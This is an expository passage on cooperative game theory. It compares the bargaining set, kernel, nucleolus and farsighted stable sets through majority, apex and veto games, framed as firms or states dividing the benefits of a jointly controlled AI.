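The lower end of the range relies on D helping B for almost nothing. If A has 1/2 and asks for 0.51 while offering C 0.49, B's counterobjection leaves D only 0.01. If D insisted on as much as C, B could offer C only x/2, where x is A's current share, and A could outbid B whenever x was below 2/3. The range would then shrink to the single division in which A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3.

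| Who is together | Share of A | Share of each small member |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| B, C and D | 0 | 1/3 |
| All four | 2/5 to 4/7 | 1/7 to 1/5 |

If B, C and D are in command, each can threaten to leave and join A. A member with a smaller share can offer A more than a member with a larger one, so the three shares must be equal.

By the same reasoning, the small holders get equal shares, q each, when all four stay together. If A tries to win over C, A can offer anything less than 1 − x. B can counter by offering C up to 1 − 2q, because it must keep q for itself and give q to D. A's threat therefore fails only if x is at least 2q, which means x is at least 2/5. If B tries to win over C and D, B can offer each of them just under (1 − q)/2, and A can match that offer to one of them only if x is at most 4/7.

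### Why some division always survives

Every division in the core is in the bargaining set, because an objection requires a coalition that can secure more than its members receive, and no such coalition exists at a core division. Iñarra and colleagues report that the two sets are the same in games with up to four players if the core is non-empty and all the players stay together. Maschler found a five-player game whose bargaining set also contains many divisions outside the core.

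The bargaining set is never empty, even when the core is. Davis and Maschler call one partner stronger than another at a given division if the first has a justified objection against the second. Domination between divisions can form a cycle in the majority game, but the "stronger than" relation between partners can't.

Their proof uses a coalition's excess, which is the amount it can secure minus what its members now receive. If A has a justified objection against B, every coalition that includes B and has at least as large an excess as A's coalition must also include A. Otherwise B could use such a coalition to match all of A's offers.

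Suppose A were stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. Each would have a coalition to object with. Suppose A's has the largest excess; the other two cases work the same way. A's coalition must include C, or A could use it to counter C's objection. It must then also include B, or C could use it to counter B's objection. But A is using this coalition to object against B, so it can't include B. Such a circle is therefore impossible, and the same argument rules out longer ones.

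At any division, then, at least one member of a coalition is safe, meaning that no partner has a justified objection against them. For a pair, the possible divisions form a line from the one that gives A nothing to the one that gives A everything. A is safe at the first end, because a holder with nothing can counter any objection by standing alone, and B is safe at the other end for the same reason. The stretch where A is safe and the stretch where B is safe together cover the line, and both include their end points, so they share at least one division. Any division they share is in the bargaining set. When two equal firms form a pair, A is safe with up to 1/2 and B is safe if A has at least 1/2, so the stretches share only the even split. In the apex game, A is safe with up to 2/3 and B is safe if A has at least 1/2, so the stretches overlap.

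For larger coalitions, Davis and Maschler replace the line with a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent and apply a topological theorem by Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz. Bezalel Peleg then extends the result to all the coalitions in a structure at once. Iñarra and colleagues give a shorter proof using the kernel, a narrower solution that always exists and lies inside the bargaining set. These proofs assume the holders can divide the prize in any proportion, so they don't cover parties who must choose one policy from a list.

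### Strange divisions that pass the test

Without the rule that nobody may receive less than they could get alone, the set of surviving divisions is called the pre-bargaining set. The lecture notes *The bargaining set* show why the rule is needed. Seven equal holders stay together, and any four can win. The pre-bargaining set then includes a division in which six of them receive 1/5 of the prize each and the seventh, A, pays in 1/5.

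A would do better by leaving with nothing, which counts as an objection against, say, G. But G can counter by forming a coalition with three other holders, since the four together need only 4/5 of the prize to keep their present shares. The objection therefore fails, although G's counterobjection does not stop A from leaving.

A fares no better by recruiting others. Suppose A approaches B, C and D, who now have 3/5 between them. Since A must end up with more than −1/5, their total can rise by less than 3/5, so at least one of them gains less than 1/5. G can match A's offer to that player and bring in E and F at their present shares, using less than the whole prize.

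The rule that Davis and Maschler added excludes this division, but the notes give another odd division that the rule allows. Five holders have one vote each, a sixth has none, and three votes win. With all six together, the bargaining set includes a division that gives each voter 1/7 and the voteless holder 2/7. If A objects to the voteless holder's share by joining B and C, one of those two gets less than 3/7. The voteless holder can match that offer, add the two remaining voters at 1/7 each, and keep 2/7, even though the new coalition would win without it.

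Majority games with many players have surprisingly unequal divisions in their bargaining sets. Schofield's *Generalised Bargaining Sets for Cooperative Games* gives an example in which any 13 of 25 equal holders can win and 13 of them have formed a coalition. Seven members get 1/7 each, and the other six get nothing. Suppose H, one of the six, objects against A, one of the seven, by offering 1/13 each to twelve holders who now have nothing. A can counter by matching H's offer to seven of those twelve and adding the five holders with nothing whom H didn't approach. The seven get 7/13 in total, which leaves A 6/13, far more than A's present 1/7.

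Even a division that gives three members 1/3 each and the other ten nothing passes the test. If H, a member with nothing, objects against A, who has 1/3, the strongest objection spreads nearly the whole prize evenly over the 21 other holders who have nothing. A needs only twelve of them, so A can match their offers with at most 12/21 of the prize and keep at least 3/7, which is more than 1/3.

The problem is that an objection is aimed at one partner, who can answer by abandoning the other well-paid members. In Schofield's stricter version, one holder can object against a whole group, which must answer with a coalition that includes all its members. If H objects against all seven at once, each of the other eighteen holders can get up to 1/18. The seven can't match this because they already have the whole prize, with nothing left to pay recruits. An equal split among the thirteen passes the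 stricter test.

Schofield did not prove that every game has a division that passes this test. A version between the two always contains at least one division, but it includes the seven-way split again.

Shenoy criticises the prediction for veto players. If every instruction needs signatures from A and at least one of two partners, the bargaining set gives A everything, whether one partner signs or both. Shenoy asks why B, one of the partners, would sign for no more than B could get alone. Shenoy proposes ignoring any objection that gains the objector no more than some small amount, so that a partner can keep up to that amount.

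### Zhou's criticisms and the newer versions

Iñarra and colleagues describe three problems that the economist Lin Zhou identified in the definition in 1994. One is that the counterobjecting coalition need not share any member with the objecting one, as when A walks out of the group of seven and G answers with a coalition of people A never approached. In a majority game with no negative shares, this can happen only if the target's share is zero. An objector who gains must have a majority, as must a target who keeps a positive share by counterobjecting, and any two majorities overlap.

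The problem is more serious if separate groups can each run something valuable, for example because they have copies of the AI. In a game that Iñarra and colleagues describe, five players together earn 5. A and B can earn 2.1 as a pair, and so can any two of C, D and E. Suppose all five stay together and take 1 each. A objects against C by leaving with B, for 1.05 each. C can counter by joining D, but that gives B no reason to stay.

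In 1991 Roger Myerson required the two coalitions to have a member in common. C would then have to win over B, who has an offer of 1.05. No coalition that includes B and C but not A can earn more than 2.1, and C, D and E all want to keep at least 1, so C can't match that offer. Equal division is no longer in the set. This is a serious drawback of the fix, because equal division is in the kernel, so the kernel no longer lies inside the bargaining set.

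Zhou also criticized the different standards for the two kinds of threat, since an objector has to gain while a counterobjector only has to offer everyone what they already have. Whether an objection is justified can also depend on which member of the coalition raises it, even if the coalition and its proposed shares are the same.

Andreu Mas-Colell's 1989 version removes both differences. A whole coalition objects to the division, and any other coalition may counter. In both the objection and the counter, at least one member must gain and none may lose. The set still includes the kernel, but it rules out fewer divisions. Shimomura (2021), in *The Bargaining Set and Coalition Formation*, cites Mas-Colell's remark that the set can be quite large.

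Zhou's *A Refined Bargaining Set of an n-Person Game and Endogenous Coalition Formation* tries to predict both which coalitions form and what shares their members get. Objections also come from whole coalitions, but the counterobjecting coalition must overlap with the objecting one, and each must have a member the other lacks.

For three equal holders, Zhou's test rules out the case in which all three stay apart, because they can object together by proposing equal thirds and nobody outside the three is left to counter. If a pair forms, the partners still split the prize evenly. If all three stay together, however, the test allows every division that gives nobody more than half. Any two who object must split the prize between them, so one of them gets at most 1/2, and the third holder can match that offer. The test still can't identify who will be left out, and neither can any other theory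 based only on the characteristic function, because the three holders are interchangeable in it.

Zhou's version also weakens a holder whose signature is indispensable. Lazarova and colleagues consider a game in which A can earn 20 with either B or C, and all three together can earn 21. Under the older definition, B and C get at most 1 each when all three cooperate. Under Zhou's, a split of 7 each survives because A and C can counter an objection by A and B. Since A can belong to both coalitions, A's ability to play B and C against each other no longer rules out the equal split.

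Lazarova and colleagues propose a set that distinguishes between threats inside a coalition and threats to leave it. A holder who leaves can only join a group that already exists, because forming a new one may require licences or other costly steps. Suppose A and B are in command in the apex game. If C and D have formed a group, either A or B could join them and win, so the set predicts an even split. If C and D are separate, A can win by joining one of them but B can't, so the set predicts that A gets everything. The drawback is that this set can be empty, as the paper shows with a seven-player game.

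Morelli (1998), in *Stable Demands and Bargaining Power in Majority Games*, restricts counterobjections in a different way. Each player names a demand at the start, and a coalition can counter an objection only by giving its members those original demands. In the apex game, suppose A demands 2/3, the others demand 1/3 each, and A and B are in command. If A tries to move to C, with 0.7 for A and 0.3 for C, C can do better by joining B and D, where each gets 1/3. If all four had instead demanded 1/2, a split between A and B that the lower end of the older range allows, the three small holders' demands would add up to 3/2, more than the 1 available, so they couldn't use those demands to stop A from moving to C for more.

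Morelli's set is never empty in weighted majority games, and it excludes wasteful coalition structures, such as all three equal holders staying apart. In games like the apex game, where every minimal winning coalition has the same number of votes, it gives each member of the winning coalition a share equal to their votes divided by the votes needed to win, so A gets 2/3 in any coalition with one small holder. Outside majority games, Morelli's set can be empty, so it lacks the guarantee that Davis and Maschler proved for the original bargaining set.

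## What do the kernel and the nucleolus predict?

In the apex game the bargaining set contains a range of divisions, because it requires only that a partner can answer each threat, however strong. Davis and Maschler (1965), in *The kernel of a cooperative game*, introduced a narrower test. It compares the best threat each partner has against the other and accepts a division only if the two are equally strong.

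### Excess and surplus

The test uses a coalition's excess, which is what the coalition can secure minus what its members now receive. Suppose the three firms of the majority game divide the AI's benefits as (0.7, 0.3, 0). B and C can secure 1 and now receive 0.3 together, so their excess is 0.7. A negative excess means the members would lose by leaving.

The surplus of A against B is the largest excess among all coalitions that include A but not B. It is the most A could gain by dropping B, if A's new partners accepted what they have now and A kept the entire gain.

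A division is in the kernel if any two partners in the same coalition have equal surpluses against each other, except that a partner who receives no more than they could get alone may have the smaller surplus, because they have nothing to hand over. Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, say that one partner "outweighs" another if the first has the larger surplus and the second has something to lose. The kernel contains the divisions in which no partner outweighs another in the same coalition.

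The exception often makes no difference. Sudhölter and Peleg (2000), in *The Positive Prekernel of a Cooperative Game*, note that dropping the exception does not change the kernel if a player who joins a coalition always adds at least what that player could get alone. Both the majority game and the apex game meet this condition.

### Three equal holders

Let A and B share control, with p for A and 1 − p for B. A's best alternative is to join C, who has nothing, so A's surplus against B is 1 − p. Likewise, B's surplus against A is p. These surpluses are equal only at p = 1/2, so the kernel, like the bargaining set, gives each partner half.

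If all three firms stay together with shares p, q and r, A's surplus against B is 1 − p − r and B's against A is 1 − q − r. These are equal only if p = q. The same holds for every pair, so each firm gets 1/3.

The kernel contains only equal thirds however much a pair can secure. If a pair is worth only 1/2, by contrast, the core and the bargaining set both contain every division that gives nobody more than half. When every instruction needs all three signatures, the core contains every division, and the kernel again gives 1/3 each. If an instruction needs A's signature and one other, the kernel gives A everything, as the core does. If B and C each had 0.1, A could gain 0.1 by joining C without B, while B could secure nothing without A, so A would outweigh B until B's share fell to zero.

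### One large holder and three small ones

In the apex game, suppose A, with two votes, shares control with B, who has one. A holds a share x of the prize and B holds 1 − x. A can win with C, who has nothing, so A's surplus is 1 − x. B can win with C and D, who both have nothing, so B's surplus is x. The kernel equates these surpluses, so A and B split the prize equally, even though A needs one new partner and B needs two.

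If B, C and D are in control, the kernel gives them 1/3 each, as the bargaining set does. If all four stay together, the three small holders get the same share, q, by the same reasoning. A's best coalition without B is A with C, which has an excess of 1 − x − q, where x is A's share. B's best coalition without A is B with C and D, which has an excess of 1 − 3q. Setting these equal gives x = 2q, and since x + 3q = 1, A gets 2/5 and each small holder gets 1/5. Montero points out that these shares are proportional to votes, and that this also holds with more small holders.

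Maschler and Peleg thought the kernel seemed to represent a central part of the bargaining set, though they said the matter needed more study. In the apex game, the kernel lies at the edge of the bargaining set, because it gives A the lowest share the set allows, both when A pairs with B and when all four stay together.

In other games the kernel's narrower test rules out implausible divisions. For example, when any three of five voters win, it rules out giving each voter 1/7 and a voteless holder 2/7. The kernel gives the voteless holder nothing. Under the rejected division, a voter's surplus against the voteless holder is 4/7, because three voters now receive 3/7. The voteless holder's surplus against a voter is only 2/7, because a coalition with three voters must also cover the voteless holder's own 2/7.

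When any 13 of 25 equal holders win, the kernel also rules out a split in which seven of the ruling thirteen get 1/7 each and the other six get nothing. One of the six could rule with the twelve outsiders for a surplus of 1, while one of the seven could do so for a surplus of only 6/7. The kernel therefore requires an equal split among the thirteen.

### The nucleolus

The kernel balances threats between two partners at a time. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, depends on the excesses of all coalitions together. It is the division whose largest excess is as small as possible. Ties are broken by making the second-largest excess as small as possible, then the third-largest, and so on.

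Iñarra and colleagues explain the nucleolus as the choice of a planner who attends first to the coalition with the greatest complaint. In one of their examples, A and B can earn 20, A and C 30, B and C 40, and all three together 42. The bargaining set gives (4, 14, 24). An equal split gives each player 14. B and C then have the greatest complaint, because their 28 is 12 less than they could earn. Moving 10 from A to B doesn't help, because A and C then have 18, which is also 12 less than they could earn. Moving 10 from A to C gives (4, 14, 24), which leaves every pair exactly 2 short. No division can reduce all three shortfalls below 2, so this is the nucleolus.

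In the majority game with all three firms together, the nucleolus is equal thirds, which leaves each pair with an excess of 1/3. In the apex game with all four together, it is (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5), which gives every minimal winning coalition 3/5 and leaves it with an excess of 2/5. No division gives all four of these coalitions more than 3/5. In the sum that proved this game's core empty, the coalition of B, C and D counts twice, and the five terms always total 3, an average of 3/5.

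Every game with at least one possible division has exactly one nucleolus. The largest excess changes smoothly as the shares change, and the possible divisions form a bounded set that includes its edges, so at least one division makes the largest excess as small as possible. The same argument applies to the second-largest excess among the divisions that do this, and so on through the finite list of excesses. If two different divisions tied for the nucleolus, the division halfway between them would be better, because a coalition with a high excess at one and a lower excess at the other would have an excess in between.

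The nucleolus is always in the kernel. The lecture notes *The Kernel* prove this by taking any division at which one partner, B, outweighs another, A, and moving a small amount from A to B.

- The excess falls for every coalition that includes B but not A.
- It rises for every coalition that includes A but not B.
- It stays the same for all the others.

Before the payment, the largest excess that rises was below the largest that falls, because B had the larger surplus. If the payment is small enough, it stays below. The list of excesses has improved, so the original division can't have been the nucleolus.

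The kernel lies inside the bargaining set. Suppose A objects to B's share in a kernel division by proposing a coalition S. If B has nothing, B can counter by standing alone. Otherwise B's surplus against A is at least as large as A's against B, so B belongs to some coalition T, without A, whose excess is at least that of S. B can counter with T, which can pay its members their present shares and match any raises A offered to members of both S and T. Those raises total less than the excess of S, because A would keep some of it.

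The nucleolus belongs to both the kernel and the bargaining set, so neither is empty in any game with at least one imputation. The nucleolus is also in the core whenever the core is non-empty, because a core division has no positive excess and the nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible.

### Stearns's payments

*Convergent transfer schemes for N-person games* (Stearns, 1968) describes a sequence of payments that leads holders to a kernel division. Each round starts with the two partners whose surpluses against each other differ the most. The one with the smaller surplus pays half the difference to the other, or everything they have above what they could get alone if that is less. The surpluses are then recalculated for the next round.

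Suppose the three equal firms stay together but start with a division of (0.8, 0.2, 0). In this game A's surplus against B equals B's share, because A and C could take everything without B. Any two partners' surpluses therefore differ by as much as their shares do, and the partner with the larger share transfers some of it to the other.

| Round | Payment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
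| 1 | A pays C 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A pays B 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | C pays A 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | A pays B 0.025 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 |

From the second round on, two pairs tie for the largest difference, and either pair may settle. The shares approach equal thirds but never reach them, because each payment is smaller than the last.

The payments don't always equalise the shares. If the four holders in the apex game start with a quarter each, A's surplus against B is 1/2 and B's surplus against A is 1/4, so B pays A 1/8.

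Holders need not follow the order exactly. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025) gives a version of Stearns's theorem in which the shares converge to a division in the kernel as long as holders keep making the largest available payment from time to time, whatever smaller payments they make in between.

Both running games have a single kernel division for each coalition structure, so where the payments end doesn't depend on where they start. In games whose kernel contains many divisions, it can. Kalai, Maschler and Owen (1975), in *Asymptotic stability and other properties of trajectories and transfer sequences*, studied what happens after a small disturbance. The payments can reliably return only to the nucleolus, and they do so exactly when it is an isolated point of the set to which they lead.

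### Comparing one holder's gain with another's

Equalising surpluses requires comparing what A would gain by leaving with what B would gain. Firms dividing revenue can compare their gains in money, but a common scale is much harder to defend when one holder is a firm that wants profit and another is a state that wants security. Maschler and Peleg wrote that the kernel reflects a balance of power if the payoffs are in units that one can compare between people. Without such units, they found the arguments that players would prefer the kernel to the rest of the bargaining set "not too convincing".

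Iñarra and colleagues report a 1997 reply by Serrano, one of the three. With everyone else's share fixed, A and B have a combined total to divide. Each has a fallback, the most they could keep by leaving the other and giving any new partners their present shares. The kernel condition is equivalent to giving each of them their fallback plus half of what remains of the total after both fallbacks are subtracted.

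In one of the survey's examples, A and B can earn 4 together, A and C 3, B and C 2, and all three 6. The kernel is (3, 2, 1), which gives A and B 5 between them. A could instead join C, give C 1 and keep 2, while B could join C, give C 1 and keep 1. Subtracting these fallbacks from 5 leaves 2, which A and B split equally, so A gets 2 + 1 = 3 and B gets 1 + 1 = 2. A's share could be anywhere from 2 to 4 without either partner falling below their fallback, and the kernel gives A the midpoint. Doubling the units in which we measure B's benefit would not change this midpoint, so the rule doesn't require a judgement about whose gains matter more.

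The Talmud contains a similar rule. Two men dispute a garment, one claiming all of it and the other half. The first gets the half that nobody else claims, and they split the contested half equally, so the shares are 3/4 and 1/4. In 1985 Aumann and Maschler modelled an estate too small to pay all its creditors as a game in which a group of creditors can secure whatever would be left after the others had been paid in full. They showed that the nucleolus of this game is the only division in which every two creditors split their combined amount by the garment rule.

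Serrano's reading is less natural when the core is empty. At equal thirds in the majority game, A and B hold 2/3 between them, but each has a fallback of 2/3 from joining C. Because the fallbacks add up to twice what the pair has, there is no range to bisect, and the formula instead makes each partner give up half of the shortfall. The arithmetic still doesn't depend on the units, but each partner gets less than their fallback, and they can't both use their fallbacks because each needs C. So for the games in which the kernel is most useful, Serrano's reply answers the objection about utility but gives the holders little reason to accept the result.

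In 1998 Serrano and Shimomura extended the kernel to games in which players can't transfer benefit one for one, but the extended version loses some of the kernel's advantages. Suppose two people must agree on how to split two dollars, and each values any money beyond the first dollar at four times the rate of the first. The extended kernel predicts three possible divisions: a dollar each, or 11/8 of a dollar for either person and 5/8 for the other. A game without one-for-one transfers may also have no kernel division.

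### A prediction that its authors found frustrating

Davis and Maschler also had doubts about the kernel as a forecast of real outcomes. In the paper that introduced it, they discussed its merits and demerits and gave an example in which the prediction "seems frustrating". They quoted other authors' opinions to help explain the example.

Montero makes a similar complaint about the apex game, calling the even split between A and B "somehow disappointing" because A seems the stronger partner. The kernel predicts this split however many small holders there are. With ten, A has nine votes and can replace B with any of the other nine, while B can win without A only by recruiting all nine. If A started with 2/3 and B with 1/3, Stearns's scheme would have A transfer 1/6 to B, although A could easily find someone else willing to accept 1/3.

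Montero traces the result to the assumption that outsiders will join a new coalition for what they get now, which is nothing. On that assumption, B can recruit nine partners as easily as A can recruit one. Suppose instead that in the four-player game C and D each demand d. A's fallback is then 1 − d and B's is 1 − 2d, so splitting the difference gives A (1 + d)/2 and B (1 − d)/2. If the outsiders demand as much as B gets, d is 1/3, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. This is the division in the main simple solution, the stable set built from prices. The kernel and that stable set therefore rest on different assumptions about what outsiders will accept. A forecaster could try to find out by asking the outsiders.

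The split may also depend on whether the outsiders have organised. Montero describes a model by Hart and Kurz in which A and B split the prize evenly if C and D have formed a group, but A gets 2/3 if C and D are separate. The kernel predicts the same split in both cases.

Montero's own model adds a bargaining procedure. In each round a random draw picks one holder, who proposes a coalition and a division. If all the proposed members accept, the bargaining ends; otherwise there is another draw. In equilibrium, before the first draw, A's expected share is 2/5 and each small holder's is 1/5, which is the kernel for all four together. However, all four never form a coalition together, because a proposer has no reason to give a share to anyone whose vote isn't needed. The kernel's division for the full group is here an average over the coalitions that might form.

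If A and B form a pair, how they divide the prize depends on how the proposer is chosen. When the holders are patient and each is equally likely to propose, A gets 8/15 on average, slightly more than half. When the chance of proposing is proportional to votes, A gets 2/3. An agreement that gave every member of an AI consortium the same right to propose motions would therefore favour the kernel's prediction, and one that gave the largest member more chances to propose would favour the stable set's.

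### The three solutions side by side

In the table, the stable set is the symmetric one for the majority game and the main simple solution for the apex game. Both games have other stable sets, which allow other divisions. The nucleolus is the same as the kernel in every row. All three solutions make the same prediction for a pair of equal holders and for a coalition of the three small ones. They differ most clearly over A and B in the apex game, which is why experimenters have used that game to test them.

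| Who is together | Stable set | Bargaining set | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority game: A and B | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Majority game: all three | 1/2 for two holders, nothing for the third | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Apex game: A and B | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 1/2 to 2/3, B 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 each |
| Apex game: B, C and D | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Apex game: all four | A 2/3 and one small holder 1/3, or 1/3 for each small holder | A 2/5 to 4/7, each small holder 1/7 to 1/5 | A 2/5, each small holder 1/5 |

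## What changes when the parties look ahead or when a seizure of control is final?

The stable set, the bargaining set and the kernel account only for a threat's immediate effects, and they assume that the losers can bargain again afterwards. Both assumptions may fail when several parties share control of an AI, because the parties can plan several moves ahead and a group that seizes control may be able to shut the others out permanently.

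### Accepting a loss on the way to a gain

In 1974 Harsanyi criticized von Neumann and Morgenstern's reason for accepting a division that some coalition could improve on. Suppose a coalition can replace a division x in the stable set with a division y outside it. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's view, the coalition gains nothing lasting, because another coalition will replace y with some division z in the set. But as Ray and Vohra explain the criticism, the first coalition may have moved to y only to bring about z. If all its members prefer z to x, they should move to y, even if that leaves them temporarily worse off.

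Suppose an instruction to the AI needs signatures from A and at least one of B and C, and that A has 0.8 of the prize while B and C have 0.1 each. If B and C both refuse to sign, the AI can't run and all three get nothing. All three would then rather sign again at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) than leave the AI idle, so B and C each go from 0.1 to 0 and then to 0.25.

Division y farsightedly dominates division x if a chain of moves leads from x to y and everyone who takes part in a move gets more at y than they had just before that move. A farsighted stable set meets the same two conditions as a stable set, with farsighted domination replacing ordinary domination. The definition ignores gains and losses along the way, so it fits a brief shutdown better than one that costs the holders months of revenue.

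### What a coalition can impose on outsiders

Harsanyi kept the original theory's assumption that a moving coalition chooses the whole division, including the shares of people outside it. This is harmless if coalitions look only one move ahead, because they care only about their own shares. It causes trouble in a chain of moves, because the outsiders' shares affect who will move next.

In the majority game at equal thirds, A alone can secure nothing, so Harsanyi's rule lets A move to any division that gives A nothing, including (0, 0, 1). This takes away B's whole share, even though A has no power over B. A and B now both have nothing, so they gain by taking command together at (0.9, 0.1, 0). Ray and Vohra cite a 2008 theorem by Béal and colleagues that, under Harsanyi's rule, every division in the majority game that gives at least two holders something is a farsighted stable set by itself.

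Ray and Vohra's repair keeps track of the coalition structure as well as the shares, and it limits what a move can do:

- Coalitions with no member among the movers stay as they are, with the same shares.
- The movers can regroup as they like and divide whatever their new coalitions can secure.
- In a simple game, if the people whom the movers leave behind can still win, they stay together and none of them immediately gets less.

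Under these rules, if A walks out on B and C, they remain in command and each keeps at least 1/3.

The two versions give opposite answers when the third holder contributes enough for a stable division to exist. Ray and Vohra's *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"* (2015) analyses a game in which each pair can earn 3 and all three players together can earn 6. Under a mild assumption about what happens to the players left behind when someone departs, the farsighted stable sets are exactly the single divisions in which all three cooperate and each gets less than half. These divisions make up the interior of the core, where every pair gets strictly more than it could earn alone. Harsanyi's version allows only divisions in which somebody gets half or more.

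Lucas's ten-player game has no stable set in the original sense, but it does have one under the repaired version. Ray and Vohra showed that giving 0.9 to each odd-numbered player and 0.1 to each even-numbered player is a farsighted stable set by itself. They left open whether every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set.

### Even splits and fixed shares

The three half-and-half splits of the majority game are also a farsighted stable set. At the split between A and B, neither would join a chain of moves that ends at another split in the set, because none of them gives anyone more than half. C would gain from such a chain, but C alone can't stop A and B from commanding the AI. From any division outside the set, two holders can move to an even split in one step. Ray and Vohra's proof covers every main simple solution, so the price-based set of the apex game is a farsighted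 stable set too.

Stable sets that fix one holder's share also exist when the parties look ahead, even if nobody has a veto. In *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, Vohra and Ray (2018) report a theorem from their 2015 paper that guarantees such sets for some simple games. The theorem applies if some group of players can block every decision, no smaller part of that group can, and the group could still do so after swapping any member for any outsider. Any two firms in the majority game form such a group.

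The parties return to the fixed share differently, however. Suppose everyone accepts that C should have 0.1, but C has 0.2 and A and B have 0.4 each. In the original theory, A and B could impose (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Under Ray and Vohra's rules they can't, because if they form a pair, they share the whole prize and C gets nothing. Instead, A and B both withdraw, which stops the AI, and then all three agree on (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). If C has less than 0.1, C can get back to 0.1 by recruiting A or B, as in the original theory.

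With three equal firms, the rules allow C's fixed share to be any amount above zero and below one half. The original theory also allowed a share of zero, meaning a lasting alliance of A and B against C, but that alliance breaks down when the firms look ahead. If A and B have half each, B can leave, which stops the AI, and then return for 0.6. A would accept the remaining 0.4 because it now has nothing.

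When one player has a veto, farsighted stable sets fix that player's share. Dutta and Vohra set out this result for the game in which an instruction needs A's signature and one other. Every farsighted stable set gives A some constant amount, strictly between 0 and 1, and lets B and C divide the rest in any way. If A takes more than that amount, B and C stop signing until A gives way, and if A has less, A stops signing. Dutta and Vohra note that stable sets in the original theory instead fixed the shares of the players without a veto.

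B and C act as a cartel, as in this game's fair stable set, and A's constant share could be 0.05 or 0.95, depending on the convention.

### One forecast for the end of a shutdown

Dutta and Vohra object that these fixed-share sets rely on contradictory expectations. Suppose a set fixes the share of A, who has the veto, at 0.5, but all three have signed an agreement that gives A 0.6. If the shares are (0.6, 0.4, 0), B will join C in refusing to sign only if B expects to end with more than 0.4. If they are (0.6, 0, 0.4), C will join B only if C expects more than 0.4. Both refusals lead to the same situation, in which the AI is idle and B and C are holding out against A. B and C will have only 0.5 to divide, so they can't both expect more than 0.4.

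Their remedy is a single forecast, which all the players share, of what will happen next in every situation, whatever led up to it. A set of divisions passes if three things hold under the forecast:

- No coalition can gain by leaving a division in the set.
- From anywhere else, each coalition that the forecast expects to move ends up better off.
- No coalition that moves has another move that would be better for all its members.

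A stronger version of the last condition also rules out a better move by any coalition that shares a member with the movers.

The half-and-half splits pass even the stronger test, as do main simple solutions in general. Anyone who moves gets, in a single step, the largest share that any division in the set gives them, so nobody has to guess how a shutdown will end.

The fixed-share sets of the majority game fail for the reason Dutta and Vohra give in the veto game. Suppose C should have 0.1 but has 0.2, while A and B have either 0.7 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.7. To reduce C's share, A and B must stop the AI and reach a new agreement among all three, with 0.9 in total for A and B. A would need more than 0.7 to gain in the first case, and B would need more than 0.7 in the second, but no single settlement can give both of them that much. Of the two kinds of stable set in the majority game, a shared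 forecast therefore leaves only the even splits, which partly answers the complaint that the theory permits everything.

In the veto game, Dutta and Vohra find sets of three divisions that pass the stronger test. One of them is:

| Who is in command | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Everyone expects a shutdown to end with all three signing at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). From that division, A would like to move to 0.7 with B alone, but B already has 0.3 and would gain nothing. When A and B are in command, C would like a shutdown, but B would gain nothing from it because B would still end up with 0.3. If A takes 0.8 and leaves the others 0.1 each, B and C both gain from a shutdown. If A has less than 0.7 and either B or C has less than 0.3, A can form a pair with that holder.

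The small holders now get a fixed amount and A's share varies, the reverse of the sets that fix A's share. That amount can be anything above zero and below one half, so consistent expectations determine the pattern of the shares in this game but not their size.

### Whether holders choose their best moves

Another weakness of farsighted domination is that it only requires movers to gain, even if another move would gain them more. Vohra and Ray illustrate this with two players who start with 1 each. Player 1 can move to a position where both have nothing, and from there player 2 can choose either (10, 10) or (0, 20). The farsighted stable set excludes the starting point because player 1 could move and hope for (10, 10). But player 2 would choose (0, 20), so player 1 should stay put.

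Dutta and Vohra's requirement that movers have no better option deals with this. Ray and Vohra replied in the published version of their paper, *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (2019), with a stricter condition that no coalition, whether or not it shares members with the movers, could do better by intervening at any point. They also loosened the requirements by letting the forecast depend on what has happened before, so the players can respond to an intervention with a settlement that is bad for one of those who intervened.

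Their theorem shows that a farsighted stable set passes if it meets two conditions. Every farsighted stable set of a simple game meets the first. The second requires that whenever a player gets more at one division in the set than at another, the set contains a division that can serve as a penalty. That division holds the player to the lower amount and gives everyone else at least as much as they would get at the division the player prefers.

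The half-and-half splits meet this condition because B and C can take half each, leaving A with nothing. Fixed-share sets also meet it, since the set that fixes C's share includes a division that gives B nothing and A everything except C's share. The set based on the apex game's prices does not. If B, C and D have 1/3 each, no division in the set gives B nothing while still giving C and D 1/3 each. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that set, though the set passes Dutta and Vohra's stronger test. Ray and Vohra's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

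*Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma on which the proof of the theorem depends. The lemma holds if we also assume that, when some members leave a coalition, what the remaining members do and get does not depend on the arrangements of people outside the old coalition.

The dispute over the majority game is about whether holders take the past into account. If they expect a shutdown to end the same way whatever caused it, the fixed-share sets fail and the even splits remain. If the settlement can depend on who had what before and who broke the last agreement, both kinds of set survive. A consortium's terms could influence which case applies. A contract that specifies default shares for restarting the AI after any stoppage would lead holders to expect the same settlement each time. Allied states with long-standing grievances are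 more likely to bargain with those grievances in mind.

### When the losers cannot come back

In all these models, a holder who loses out can take part in the next move. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, drop this assumption. They were thinking of political struggles in which a group with more guns eliminates a group with fewer. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition can permanently remove everyone else if it has more than half of the total power of the players still in the game. The winners can then turn on each other in the same way, and they can't commit in advance to any division of the prize. When the removals stop, the survivors share the prize in proportion to their power.

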